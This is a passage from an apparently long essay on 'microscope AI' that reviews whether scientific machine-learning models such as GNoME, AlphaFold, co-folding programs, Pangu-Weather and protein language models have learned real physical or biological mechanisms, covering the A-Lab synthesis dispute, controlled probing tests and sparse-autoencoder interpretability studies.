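One product, Mg₃NiO₄, shows how they reasoned. In the predicted crystal, magnesium and nickel occupy separate positions, which should produce an extra X-ray peak at about 21 degrees. The peak was missing. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide also mix in any proportion, and the repeating unit of the mixture changes size steadily, from 4.214 ångströms for pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 for pure nickel oxide. A mixture of three parts magnesium to one part nickel should measure

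0.75 × 4.214 + 0.25 × 4.172 ≈ 4.203 ångströms,

and A-Lab's product measured 4.203. The robots had almost certainly made an ordinary mixture of the two oxides. Five other products were probably variants of Naples yellow, a pigment used in ancient Egypt.

Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the X-ray data from published graphs. They don't claim that their own interpretations are final or that the ordered compounds are impossible to make. They accepted three products as correct, all of which other chemists had reported between 2021 and 2023. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) supports their main point with an automated search that found the same known disordered compounds for 16 of A-Lab's products.

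Gerbrand Ceder, whose group ran A-Lab, replied in December 2023 with more data that he said confirmed the results, according to Chemistry World. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reports that he also conceded that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns better, and that he said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

*Nature* later published an *Author Correction*, in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that they had meant the compounds were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They re-analysed the patterns by hand, with reviewers checking their work, and confirmed 36 of 40 successes. They called four inconclusive and removed a compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The word "novel" no longer appears in the paper's title.

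The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as success. The correction counts partly disordered versions of a target, which Leeman and colleagues would not accept as the predicted compound. Their stricter standard is better for judging predictions, because often only the ordering of its atoms distinguished the predicted compound from one chemists already knew.

### What chemists have made since

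*Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) also compared the list with experimental records and found 17 GNoME structures that experimenters had recently made. Aykol (2024), one of GNoME's developers, cited a paper by Miura and colleagues as a case where the database helped chemists make new materials. There seems to be no published count of compounds that chemists made because GNoME had listed them.

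The best recent evidence on such lists comes from other databases. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) chose 34 three-element compounds on or near the hull from the Materials Project and two similar collections. They melted the elements together in an electric arc and examined the products with X-rays. Eight compounds formed an ordered structure listed in one of the databases, though in two cases it was not the structure predicted to be most stable. Ten formed a disordered version, and most of the rest separated into other substances. Earlier tests that they summarise had very different results.

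| Predictions tested | Attempted | Formed | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| One well-understood chemical family | 16 | 15 | None reported before |
| Sulfides and selenides in little-known systems | 15 | 0 | |
| Targets from public databases | 16 | 7 | Six reported before |
| A-Lab, after the correction | 57 | 36 | Includes partly disordered versions |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 8 | Three reported before |

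The best result came from a family for which chemists already had good intuitions about stability. Of the 31 targets that appeared in more than one database, 14 were below the hull in one and above it in another.

Di Gianluca and colleagues then found a simple filter. It selects targets that are below the hull in one particular database, have a low predicted chance of disorder, and have a structure that is stable against its own vibrations. Eleven targets passed, and eight of them formed. None of the other 23 formed. The researchers derived the filter from these same 34 results, so it needs to be tested on new compounds.

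Two parts of the filter came from other black-box predictors. A neural network estimated the chance of disorder from the chemical formula alone, and MatterSim, a learned interatomic potential, predicted how the atoms vibrate. An interatomic potential predicts the forces on atoms, which lets researchers simulate how they move. Merchant and colleagues trained one on GNoME's calculations and used it to look for solids that conduct ions well, which batteries need. This kind of potential can be useful even if nobody makes a crystal from the list, so counts of synthesised compounds understate the project's contribution.

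Later generators haven't clearly done better. Microsoft's MatterGen proposes new crystals directly, whereas GNoME filters a large set of candidates. MatterGen's developers chose TaCr₂O₆ for a laboratory demonstration and obtained a disordered form. According to Di Gianluca and colleagues, chemists had already made that form in 1971. In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt (2026) argues that the compound was in MatterGen's training data. One compound can't establish a success rate, but it shows that a newer method can have the same problem with disorder.

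### Releasing predictions and using them

DeepMind could produce predictions easily, so its release of 381,000 of them is little evidence of what chemists wanted. Berkeley Lab announced that the predictions would go into the Materials Project, where anyone can search them, but a prediction in a database may never be used. Much of the published work on GNoME's list comes from other computational researchers who filter it or look for faults in it.

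The laboratory in the earlier example chose between a useful prediction and an uncertain attempt at extraction, but a chemist looking at GNoME's list often has no useful prediction. A biologist who studies a protein usually wants to know its shape, which AlphaFold predicts. A chemist who wants a better battery needs to know how to make a compound and how it will behave, and she can't learn either from the compound's energy at absolute zero. If she ignores the list, she isn't choosing prediction over understanding, since she may have no use for either the prediction or an explanation of it.

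Inspecting GNoME's networks could hardly have revealed how to make the compound, because they learned from the energies of ordered crystals, with no information about furnace temperatures, starting powders or failed attempts. The networks might represent something related to the compound's uses, since some useful properties depend on its structure. But researchers can calculate many of those properties directly from the predicted structure.

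Disorder is the strongest case for inspecting the networks. A probe might have shown that they represent zirconium and hafnium almost identically, which would have warned the developers to doubt entries that put the two elements on separate sites in a crystal. But chemists already knew how similar the two elements are, and anyone could have swapped them in a crystal and checked whether the predicted energy changed. The developers needed to apply existing chemical knowledge, as Cheetham and Seshadri recommended, more than they needed to extract new knowledge from the networks.

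GNoME's networks predicted the energies of crystals with five or more elements fairly well, although they weren't trained on any. They may therefore have learned general patterns in how elements combine that are simpler than a DFT calculation and that nobody has written down. A chemist could use such a pattern to design a compound without searching a list. Extracting one would be microscope AI, though it would explain stability only at absolute zero and wouldn't show whether a predicted crystal can be made.

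So far, researchers have mostly tried to close that gap by training more predictors. *Synthesizability Prediction of Crystalline Structures with Structure-Aware Feature Learning and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) presents a model that estimates whether chemists can make a given crystal. It gave high scores to two compounds that other groups made in 2025, but two successes mean little unless we know how many other high-scoring compounds failed. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* applied a similar model to GNoME's list. Of the four-element crystals the model classed as possible to make, 81 per cent contained at least three metals, compared with 23 per cent of the four-element crystals that chemists have made. Many of its predictions were therefore for compounds unlike those in the experimental record, and its accuracy is hardest to check for such compounds.

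Such models are trained mostly on successes, because chemists seldom publish failed syntheses. Di Gianluca and colleagues want researchers to report failed syntheses as well as successful ones. A model trained on those records might learn why some compounds form and others don't, and people could then look for those reasons inside the model.

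## Controlled tests of whether accurate models contain the mechanism

People can find a mechanism inside a model only if the model has learned it, and accurate predictions don't prove that it has. Experimenters can check by giving the model a case where the true mechanism and a shortcut give different answers. They don't have to look inside the model, but they usually have to know the true mechanism already, so most of these tests concern physics that people worked out long ago.

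### Orbits without gravity

In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler showed that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His rules predict a planet's position very well, but they don't explain why the orbits are ellipses and apply only to orbits. Isaac Newton later derived them from general laws of motion and gravity. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns something like Newton's law of gravity.

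They simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position in a sequence. On solar systems left out of the training, its R² was above 0.9999, meaning that its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions.

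To find out what else the network had learned, they devised an "inductive bias probe". Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to favor one kind of rule when many rules would fit the few examples it has. Although the method is called a probe, it does not examine the network's internal activity.

The board game Othello gives the simplest example. Players take turns placing pieces on 64 squares, and different lists of moves can lead to the same position. A network trained only on lists of moves never sees the board. If it has learned to keep track of the board anyway, it should treat two lists alike whenever they lead to the same position. The test goes like this:

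1. Label every board position 0 or 1 at random.
2. Take 100 lists of moves, give each the label of the position it leads to, and train a copy of the network a little further on them (fine-tuning).
3. Use this copy to label lists that were not in the 100.
4. Repeat with fresh copies until there are 100 sets of random labels.
5. Compare the labels that each copy gives to pairs of lists.

Let φ(x) be the position that list x leads to, and m(x) the label that a copy gives to x. The two scores are

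same-position score = P(m(x) = m(x′)) for pairs with φ(x) = φ(x′),

different-position score = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′)) for pairs with φ(x) ≠ φ(x′),

both rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network that labelled every list 0 would do perfectly on the first score and fail the second, so the test needs both.

A transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 and 0.62, although its top predicted move was legal 99.9 per cent of the time. Its different-position score was only 0.46 for positions with the same legal moves, compared with 0.63 for positions with different ones. It apparently tracked the board mainly to the extent needed to predict legal moves.

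These scores are hard to interpret by themselves. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84 under the same procedure, which is better overall. But when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned both networks to tell which player had more pieces on the board, the one trained on games was right 95.6 per cent of the time and the other 75.4 per cent. Training on games had taught the network something useful about the board that the two scores did not reflect.

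For orbits, the counterpart of the board position is the state of the system, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities that together determine where each planet goes next. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of this state and fine-tuned a copy of the network on each. They compared the results with those of an "oracle", a simple model given the true state. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

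They also fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force itself, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. After training on 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest badly. In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to summarise its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance at all. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples.

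The comparison favours the oracle, because it was given the planet's mass, which the force depends on. A planet much lighter than its sun follows nearly the same orbit whatever its mass, so almost nothing about the mass can be inferred from the positions. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a new network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which can be inferred from the motion of both bodies. The formula that best fit this network's predictions was F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is still wrong, although it correctly makes the force weaken with distance.

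So the network didn't use Newton's law when it had to learn a related task from a few examples. It might still have contained quantities that fine-tuning failed to bring out. This matters for microscope AI because researchers who look inside a network might find quantities that it doesn't readily use on a new task.

### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) did look inside the network that Vafa's team had released, and they found a more basic fault. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own list of numbers, which started out random and changed during training, so neighbouring bins began as unrelated as distant ones. Probing the trained network for the coordinates gave an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud of points. A network that represents positions this badly can hardly compute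 a distance, let alone a force that depends on the distance squared.

They then trained small transformers on simulated orbits without bins. They added noise to the past positions during training to stop small errors from building up, and varied how many past positions the network received. With 100, a probe could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the probe could read the force almost perfectly (about 0.999), but the ellipse less well (about 0.9). Two successive positions are enough to calculate the next one from Newton's law, but too few to determine an ellipse.

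The network with the longer history also made better forecasts, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A team that kept its most accurate model would therefore have kept the one that represents the force less well. Inspecting that model would still have been useful, because it would have led to the ellipse, a major discovery in astronomy that Newton built on.

Liu and colleagues gave every sun in their simulations the same mass, so they tested how force depends on distance but not on mass. Their probes also have the usual limits. They tried a history of two positions because they knew the form of Newton's law. A scientist studying an unknown system wouldn't know how much history to allow, but could train several networks with different amounts of history and compare them.

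### Proteins and their binding sites

AlphaFold may have learned part of the mechanism behind protein folding. A protein generally folds into a shape with low energy, so a function that gives the energy of any shape would explain why one shape is stable and another isn't. In 2022, James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov reported evidence that AlphaFold 2 had learned an approximate version of this function. When they gave it candidate structures instead of the related sequences it normally relies on, its confidence scores ranked the candidates by quality better than existing methods did. They suggested that AlphaFold uses related sequences mainly to find roughly the right shape, then refines it with the learned energy function. However, a network could also rank structures well by recognising what proteins usually look like, and a ranking test can't easily distinguish that from having learned an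 energy function.

Even a perfect energy function of this kind wouldn't describe how the chain reaches its final shape. Also in 2022, Carlos Outeiral, Daniel Nissley and Charlotte Deane compared experimental data with folding pathways derived from AlphaFold 2 and other predictors. They concluded that the predictors were not learning the physics of folding. This is unsurprising, since the structures used to train AlphaFold showed only the final shape.

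The most direct test concerns co-folding programs, newer programs that predict a protein together with a small molecule bound to it. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) gave four of these programs proteins whose binding sites they had deliberately ruined. They started with CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They made three versions of it, each with all 11 amino acids that touch the ATP replaced, and ran physical simulations to estimate how often ATP would still be bound.

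| Replacement for the 11 amino acids | ATP bound in simulation | Where the programs put ATP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | All four in the right place |
| Glycine, which removes the side chains that held ATP | 42% | All four still in the pocket, in much the same position |
| Phenylalanine, which fills the pocket with bulky rings | 0% | Two entirely inside the pocket, the others shifted but still drawn towards it |
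| Amino acids with opposite properties | 0% | In the original pocket, with little change in position |

The glycine result is the weakest evidence against the programs, because the simulation also left ATP bound 42 per cent of the time. The other two results are strong evidence. Several predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. CDK2 was in the programs' training data, so Masters and colleagues repeated the test on MEK1, which was not. Three of the four programs correctly placed the molecule that binds to MEK1 and kept it there through all three changes. The researchers also altered 285 other complexes and ran them through AlphaFold 3. Whichever change they made, AlphaFold 3 kept the molecule in the same place in more than half of the complexes it had originally predicted correctly.

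The programs did respond to some changes. When Masters and colleagues added methyl groups one at a time to a glucose molecule, to block the bonds that hold it in the pocket, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved it out. Chai-1 moved it out after the first methyl group, and they say it responded as expected. But in their own simulation, glucose with one methyl group is still bound 81 per cent of the time, and only the second methyl group drives it out. When they replaced the negatively charged part of ATP with a strongly positive one, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved part of the molecule away, but the other two programs hardly reacted.

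The design leaves some doubt about what the networks contain. These programs receive related sequences and known structures along with the protein itself, and changing 11 amino acids probably doesn't change which sequences and structures the database search returns. Most of the input therefore still describes a protein that binds ATP. A network might have learned that like charges repel and still produce the wrong answer because this other evidence outweighs it. The failure is serious for a chemist who relies on the prediction, but less conclusive about whether a researcher could extract anything about electric charge from the network.

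*Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* found that the accuracy of cofolding programs depends strongly on how closely a complex resembles their training data. If a program does well mostly on complexes like those it was trained on, inspecting it is more likely to reveal patterns from those complexes than general rules of binding.

### Disturbances in an artificial atmosphere

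Learned weather models do better on some tests of this kind. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) started Pangu-Weather from a steady average atmosphere, which never occurs in reality, instead of a real day's weather. They then added one local disturbance at a time and compared the results with textbook physics.

In the model, a constant source of heat in the tropics produced the nearby pattern of winds and pressure that theory predicts, along with large waves that travelled towards the poles. Another disturbance grew into a realistic mid-latitude storm. The model's winds adjusted until the pressure differences balanced the effect of the Earth's rotation. An area of low pressure over the subtropical Atlantic grew into a hurricane, but only if it began more than about 5 hectopascals deep. Real hurricanes draw their energy from moist air,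 and the low never grew into one in the model when the humidity was set to zero.

Because nothing in the training data looked like these experiments, the model can't have got the answers by finding a similar day in the past. It must have learned how a local patch of atmosphere responds to heat, pressure and moisture. Hakim and Masanam suggest using the model to try out ideas before running a physical model that needs much more computation. Researchers would then be learning about the weather from the trained model's outputs.

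Tests with very small disturbances gave a different result. In the atmosphere, a tiny error grows extremely fast at small scales and then spreads to larger ones. This butterfly effect limits how far ahead anyone can forecast, no matter how good the starting data. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig found that Pangu-Weather doesn't reproduce it, since errors in its forecasts grow at the same moderate rate however small they are at the start. They later found the same fault in learned models with quite different designs.

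In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) traced this to the training data. They first trained a network to run the weather backwards. It reconstructed past weather with useful skill up to 6.5 days back, compared with 9.1 days ahead for an ordinary forecast. Physical models can't do this, because friction and mixing destroy information and errors grow rapidly when the equations run in reverse. The network must therefore have learned smoother dynamics than the real atmosphere's.

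To see why, they used Lorenz 96, a standard set of equations, with 8 slow variables coupled to 256 fast ones. They trained some networks only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, similar to how weather models learn from ERA5. These networks forecast well and showed no butterfly effect. Networks trained on all the variables at the shortest interval reproduced the rapid growth of errors, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

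A small error grows roughly as

e(t) = e(0) · exp(λt),

where λ is the growth rate. For the slow variables, λ was about eight times smaller in the network with the incomplete data, so an error took about eight times as long to grow by a given factor. The network had learned the average effect of the fast variables without the fast variables themselves, which are what make errors grow so quickly.

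Pangu-Weather, which has separate networks for 24-hour and one-hour steps, shows the same trade-off. The 24-hour network stays useful for 9.3 days. The hourly network's errors grow much more like a physical model's, but it stays useful for only 2 days. It also has to run 24 times as often, which gives its errors more chances to build up. The Lorenz experiments suggest that the extra steps aren't the whole explanation, since networks trained on the slow variables alone mostly kept their slow error growth even at the shortest interval. The hourly network also isn't more physical in every way, since it produces too much variation at the smallest scales.

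Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out that a learned model isn't necessarily wrong when it disagrees with a physical one. Microscope AI couldn't extract small, fast processes from a network whose training data left them out. But physical models need approximate formulas for the average effect of those processes, and these formulas are a leading source of error. If a learned model contains a better approximation, meteorologists would have good reason to want it.

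### Storms stronger than any in the training data

A model that contains the general mechanism of a hurricane should be able to forecast one stronger than any in its training data. Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues tested this in 2025 by training versions of FourCastNet without any storms of Category 3 or above. These versions could not forecast Category 5 storms properly, although they predicted everyday weather about as well as a version trained on all the storms. When the researchers removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model had some success with Category 5 storms there. It had evidently learned something about intense storms that carries over from one ocean to another, but it could not extrapolate from weaker storms to intense ones.

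This complicates Hakim and Masanam's result. Pangu-Weather could simulate a hurricane developing in an artificial atmosphere, but its training data included many real hurricanes, and each patch of the artificial one may have resembled something in that data. Unusual behaviour also makes storms harder for the model to predict, even when they aren't especially strong. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted storm tracks more accurately than physical models overall between 2020 and 2024, but less accurately for the rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

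Newer models have improved. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three of them on 178 tropical cyclones. The two in operational use outperformed ECMWF's physical ensemble by a larger margin near cyclones than globally. Even after further training on ECMWF's more detailed analyses, the models produced storms similar in strength to those in the coarser ERA5 data. But once the comparison allowed for this, the relation between wind and pressure matched the detailed data. That suggests the models can learn part of a storm's structure correctly while getting its strength wrong. These findings don't overturn the 2025 result, because these models' training data included strong storms.

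### Genes that rise and fall together

Biologists studying how genes control one another have a weaker theory to test models against. Geneformer and scGPT are large models trained on the activity of genes in individual cells. Researchers hope to use them to predict the effects of switching a gene off, which could point to new drugs. According to Posner and colleagues, one study found that such models don't yet predict these effects better than simpler baselines. Another examined attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much each gene's representation draws on the others. The attention patterns mostly reflected which genes are active together, and did not reflect which genes control which.

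The difference matters because two genes can rise and fall together when a third controls both. Switching off one of the two would then leave the other unchanged, however strong the correlation. This is the rain dance problem again, since the models were trained mostly on cells nobody had interfered with. The attention study is weaker evidence than the failed predictions because information about regulation could be stored elsewhere in the network, but then the network's predictions should beat a simple baseline.

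### Whether training has to supply the explanation

Posner and colleagues draw on the studies of cells and orbits to argue more generally that interpretability explains the model, not the world, and that the main obstacle is that models often fail to learn real mechanisms. They use an old example from philosophy. Given the angle of the sun, anyone can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, or the shadow's length from the height. Only the second calculation explains anything, because the pole causes the shadow, but ordinary training rewards both equally.

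They define a good explanation as a small set of mechanisms that accounts for a wide range of observations, and they want training to search for one directly. In outline, their proposed model would minimise

prediction error + complexity of its mechanisms + a penalty for not reusing them across different systems.

A network trained this way on both orbits and falling objects, for example, would do better by learning one law of gravity than by learning a separate rule for each. No existing system does all of this. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf also accept that ordinary models might learn such structure simply by growing larger.

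The strongest example Posner and colleagues give is Vafa's orbit network. In their reply, Liu and colleagues obtained a nearly perfect representation of force from a standard transformer by removing the bins, adding noise and shortening its history. This supports the view that training determines what a model contains. But the changes were a few ordinary design choices, with no library of reusable mechanisms, so the remedy may be much simpler than the one Posner and colleagues propose.

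A failure in a toy problem also may not carry over to the largest models. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's position at 450 times and the size of the force at 10 of them, without saying that these numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other times were poor. All three could have stated Newton's law if asked, so the test shows only that they didn't recognise where it applied, and much stronger models have appeared since. The objection that larger models might do better is weaker for scientific predictors, because AlphaFold 2 has roughly as many parameters as Vafa's orbit network.

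The stronger objection to Posner and colleagues is that a model can contain part of a mechanism. Pangu-Weather responds correctly to heat and moisture but not to tiny errors. AlphaFold may have learned which shapes are stable without learning how a protein reaches them. Researchers could extract such partial knowledge from models trained in the ordinary way if they checked where it stops being true. Controlled tests are useful for this because they can show in advance which parts of a model deserve inspection.

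This evidence bears on only one of the four doubts about microscope AI, the one about extraction. In the orbit and weather experiments, the more accurate forecaster was further from the underlying physics, a difficulty that Hubinger and Olah barely discussed. Hubinger focused mainly on the state of the tools, and Olah expected concepts to become clearer as middling models improved.

A team that wants the mechanism may therefore have to train a second model for inspection and accept that it forecasts less well. This adds work to microscope AI, though perhaps not much. ECMWF trained AIFS in only about three days, and a centre could keep forecasting with its best model while researchers studied the other. The harder problem is how to train the second model when nobody knows what the mechanism looks like. Liu and colleagues did know.

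## Interpretability studies of scientific models

Most of the controlled tests relied on a model's outputs. Since late 2024, several groups have also studied the internal activity of scientific models, mostly with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Most of what they have found is already familiar to biologists and meteorologists.

Inspecting a scientific model can have three outcomes. Researchers may recover a known concept, which shows that their method works. They may find that changing a feature changes the prediction, which shows that the model uses that feature. Or they may arrive at a new claim about nature and confirm it with evidence from outside the model. Microscope AI depends on the third outcome.

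### From activity to named features

ESM-2 is a protein language model. Its developers hid about 15 per cent of the amino acids in each sequence and trained the network to predict them from the rest. The smallest version has six layers, and each layer outputs 320 numbers for each amino acid. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) ran five million proteins through this version, recorded the outputs of each layer, and trained SAEs with 10,240 features on these outputs.

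They used the standard loss, with its sparsity term λ Σ fᵢ. Many later studies drop that term and fix the number of active features instead. A "TopK" SAE computes

f = TopK(W(h − b)), ĥ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ,

where W is a matrix learned in training and TopK sets all but the k largest strengths to zero. Training then only has to minimise the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖².

To find out what the features meant, Simon and Zou turned to Swiss-Prot, a database in which curators have marked the parts of proteins with known roles. They compared each feature with 433 concepts from the database. Precision is the share of the feature's active positions that carry the concept's label, and recall is the share of labelled cases that the feature finds. The two combine into a score between 0 and 1:

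F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Many labels cover a whole domain, a section of protein hundreds of amino acids long, while a feature may be active at only one or two positions in it. For example, one feature is active at two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain. Its precision is perfect, but its recall is 0.011, so its F1 is about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted a domain as found if the feature was active anywhere inside it, which raises this feature's recall and F1 to 1. This is sensible, but it makes matches much easier to get. A feature with a high score reliably appears within the labelled region but may cover little of it.

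Researchers test whether a model uses a feature by changing the feature's strength partway through a prediction. An SAE never reconstructs the activity perfectly, so they add the reconstruction error back in to avoid disturbing anything else. If they multiply the strength of feature j by 1 + γ, the activity becomes

h′ = h + γfⱼdⱼ,

and the rest of the network runs as usual.

### Protein language models

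In ESM-2, Simon and Zou found up to 2,548 features per layer that matched a known concept with an F1 above 0.5, compared with at most 46 neurons. The features covered up to 143 concepts, while the neurons covered 15. Simon and Zou then repeated the analysis on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights. They still found hundreds of features for individual amino acids but none for the biological concepts, so the concepts must come from ESM-2's training.

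Simon and Zou also edited three ESM-2 features active on glycine, an amino acid that occurs at every third position in collagen. They took a short sequence with one glycine and hid the amino acid three places further along. Strengthening the three features at the visible glycine made the model more likely to predict glycine at the hidden position. Strengthening features that simply detect glycine changed only the prediction at the edited position. ESM-2 therefore uses the three features to continue a repeating pattern, though Simon and Zou chose this pattern because it was easy to measure.

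Simon and Zou came closest to a new claim with features that were active where Swiss-Prot had no label. One was active on a Nudix box, a known motif, in a protein whose Swiss-Prot entry didn't mention it. Another database, InterPro, already listed the motif, so the feature revealed a missing label in Swiss-Prot rather than new biology. They also proposed new binding sites in bacterial enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules, but said that these still needed validation.

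Larger models contain more recognisable concepts. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports matches for 233 of 476 concepts in the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2, and for 72 or 95 in the 8-million-parameter version, depending on the type of SAE. This result fits Olah's expectation that concepts become clearer as models improve, but it can't test his guess that they eventually become alien, because the score counts only concepts people already have.

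Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, built InterProt, a similar tool also for ESM-2. They describe part of their aim as "studying the model to study the biology", which is close to a definition of microscope AI. They present the features as a source of hypotheses about biological mechanisms.

Researchers have also applied SAEs to DNA models. *PairSAE* (Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) lists Evo 2, a large model of genomes, among those from which researchers have obtained interpretable features.

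Other researchers have used such features to predict what enzymes do. ESMC-6B, a protein language model released in January 2026, came with an SAE and a description, written by GPT-5, of each of its 16,384 features. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used these features to sort 4,868 microbial enzymes into 161 classes. A simple classifier chose the right class for 85.6 per cent of the test proteins, compared with 80.5 per cent for BLASTp, the usual method of finding the most similar known protein. BLASTp found no match for 123 of the 974 test proteins. For these, a simpler version of the classifier ranked the right class in its top five 62.1 per cent of the time.

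Hu and colleagues also list 169,859 groups of poorly understood proteins that may be enzymes and still need to be tested experimentally. They found these candidates through a keyword search of existing annotations rather than by examining the model with the SAE.

One study, *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2*, compared features with laboratory data. It examined mutations that weaken features for known concepts, such as the site where a protein binds ATP. The more positions at which a mutation silenced such a feature, the more function the protein had lost in experiments. This is good evidence that the features correspond to something real in proteins, although biologists already knew the concepts.

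*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* comes closer to making a new claim. Nanobodies are small antibody fragments, and drug developers want them to withstand heat. The features linked to high melting temperatures corresponded to known stabilising amino acids and to some that nobody had characterised, which the paper calls "candidate" stabilising residues. A laboratory could test a candidate by replacing that amino acid and measuring the nanobody's new melting temperature.

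### Models that fold and design proteins

Like AlphaFold, ESMFold predicts a protein's shape, but it doesn't look up related sequences. It runs the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 and passes the output through a folding trunk of 48 blocks. The trunk keeps one list of numbers for each amino acid and another for each pair, an arrangement that AlphaFold 2 introduced.

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, Not Sequence*, trained SAEs on both kinds of list at five depths. To find out what the trunk contributes, they fitted probes to ESM-2's activity, then added the trunk's features and measured the improvement. The score for predicting whether two amino acids touch rose from 0.636 to 0.954, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score for predicting whether an amino acid is buried inside the protein stayed at 0.827. ESM-2 apparently supplies most of the model's information about individual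 amino acids, and the trunk computes how they fit together. An engineer might use this finding about ESMFold, but biologists learn nothing new about proteins from it.

The study also traced circuits, chains in which one feature influences another deeper in the network. To check the links, Liu, Fan and colleagues removed the earlier feature and compared the effect with that of a matched control edit. The later feature changed 1.42 times as much as under the control, so the links are real on average, but the control edit alone produced a change about 70 per cent as large.

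The researchers judged about 73 per cent of the links to agree with known biochemistry. For example, a feature for leucine feeds one for contacts between distant parts of the chain, which fits, because leucine tends to lie in the protein's core, where such parts meet. They rejected a link from glycine and histidine to disulfide bonds, because only cysteines form those bonds. A rejected link could be a fault in the model, a wrong label or a relation that biologists don't know about, and the study's method can't distinguish between these. Researchers who accept only the links that agree with textbooks will therefore reject any new discovery along with the errors.

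Liu, Fan and colleagues also used features to flag cysteines as bonded in 201 proteins without functional labels. Of the 1,121 cysteines flagged, 594 had a suitable partner nearby. But they measured the distances in predicted structures, so they were checking one prediction against another.

Migliorini and colleagues studied Boltz-2, a co-folding program that also predicts how tightly the protein and the small molecule bind. A complex with 500 units, each an amino acid or part of the small molecule, has 250,000 ordered pairs, so a separate set of features for every pair would be unreadable. PairSAE instead gives each unit i one set of features fᵢ and uses it to reconstruct both kinds of activity:

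ŝᵢ = Afᵢ + a, ẑᵢⱼ = Bfᵢ + Cfⱼ + c.

Here s is the activity for a single unit, z is the activity for a pair, and the other letters are learned matrices and constants. Leaving out some refinements, training minimises

Σᵢ ‖sᵢ − ŝᵢ‖² + (1/N) Σᵢⱼ ‖zᵢⱼ − ẑᵢⱼ‖²,

where N is the number of units. The factor 1/N stops the pairs, which are far more numerous, from dominating. This design has a cost. Because the reconstruction of a pair simply adds a contribution from each unit, it may struggle with anything that depends on the particular combination, such as whether two amino acids touch. In ESMFold, that was exactly what the trunk added.

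At one layer of Boltz-2, PairSAE's features matched 29.1 per cent of the known concepts, compared with 0.8 per cent for individual neurons in a version of ESM-2. These figures are hard to compare because they come from different models as well as different methods.

Migliorini and colleagues also used 291 of the 16,384 features to account for about 53 per cent of the variation in the binding strengths that Boltz-2 predicts. They didn't compare the features with measured binding strengths or try editing the features. Most of the ten most influential features were active on the small molecule. These would probably interest a chemist most, but the researchers couldn't say what they meant because few annotations exist for the small molecule.

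In *FoldSAE*, Szymczak, Zarzecki and colleagues (2025) edited features in RFdiffusion, a program that designs new protein shapes. Strengthening the features linked to helices and weakening those linked to their absence steadily increased the amount of helix in the designs. Edits that were too strong produced badly formed structures. The team assessed the designs by computer and did not make the proteins.

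### Storms inside GraphCast

GraphCast divides the globe into 40,962 points and holds 512 numbers for each point at each of its 16 layers. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) ran it for one six-hour step from every starting time in 40 years of past weather. This gave them 2.39 billion lists of 512 numbers from layer 8 alone. They trained TopK sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on these lists, including one with 4,096 features, of which 32 could be active at any given point on the globe.

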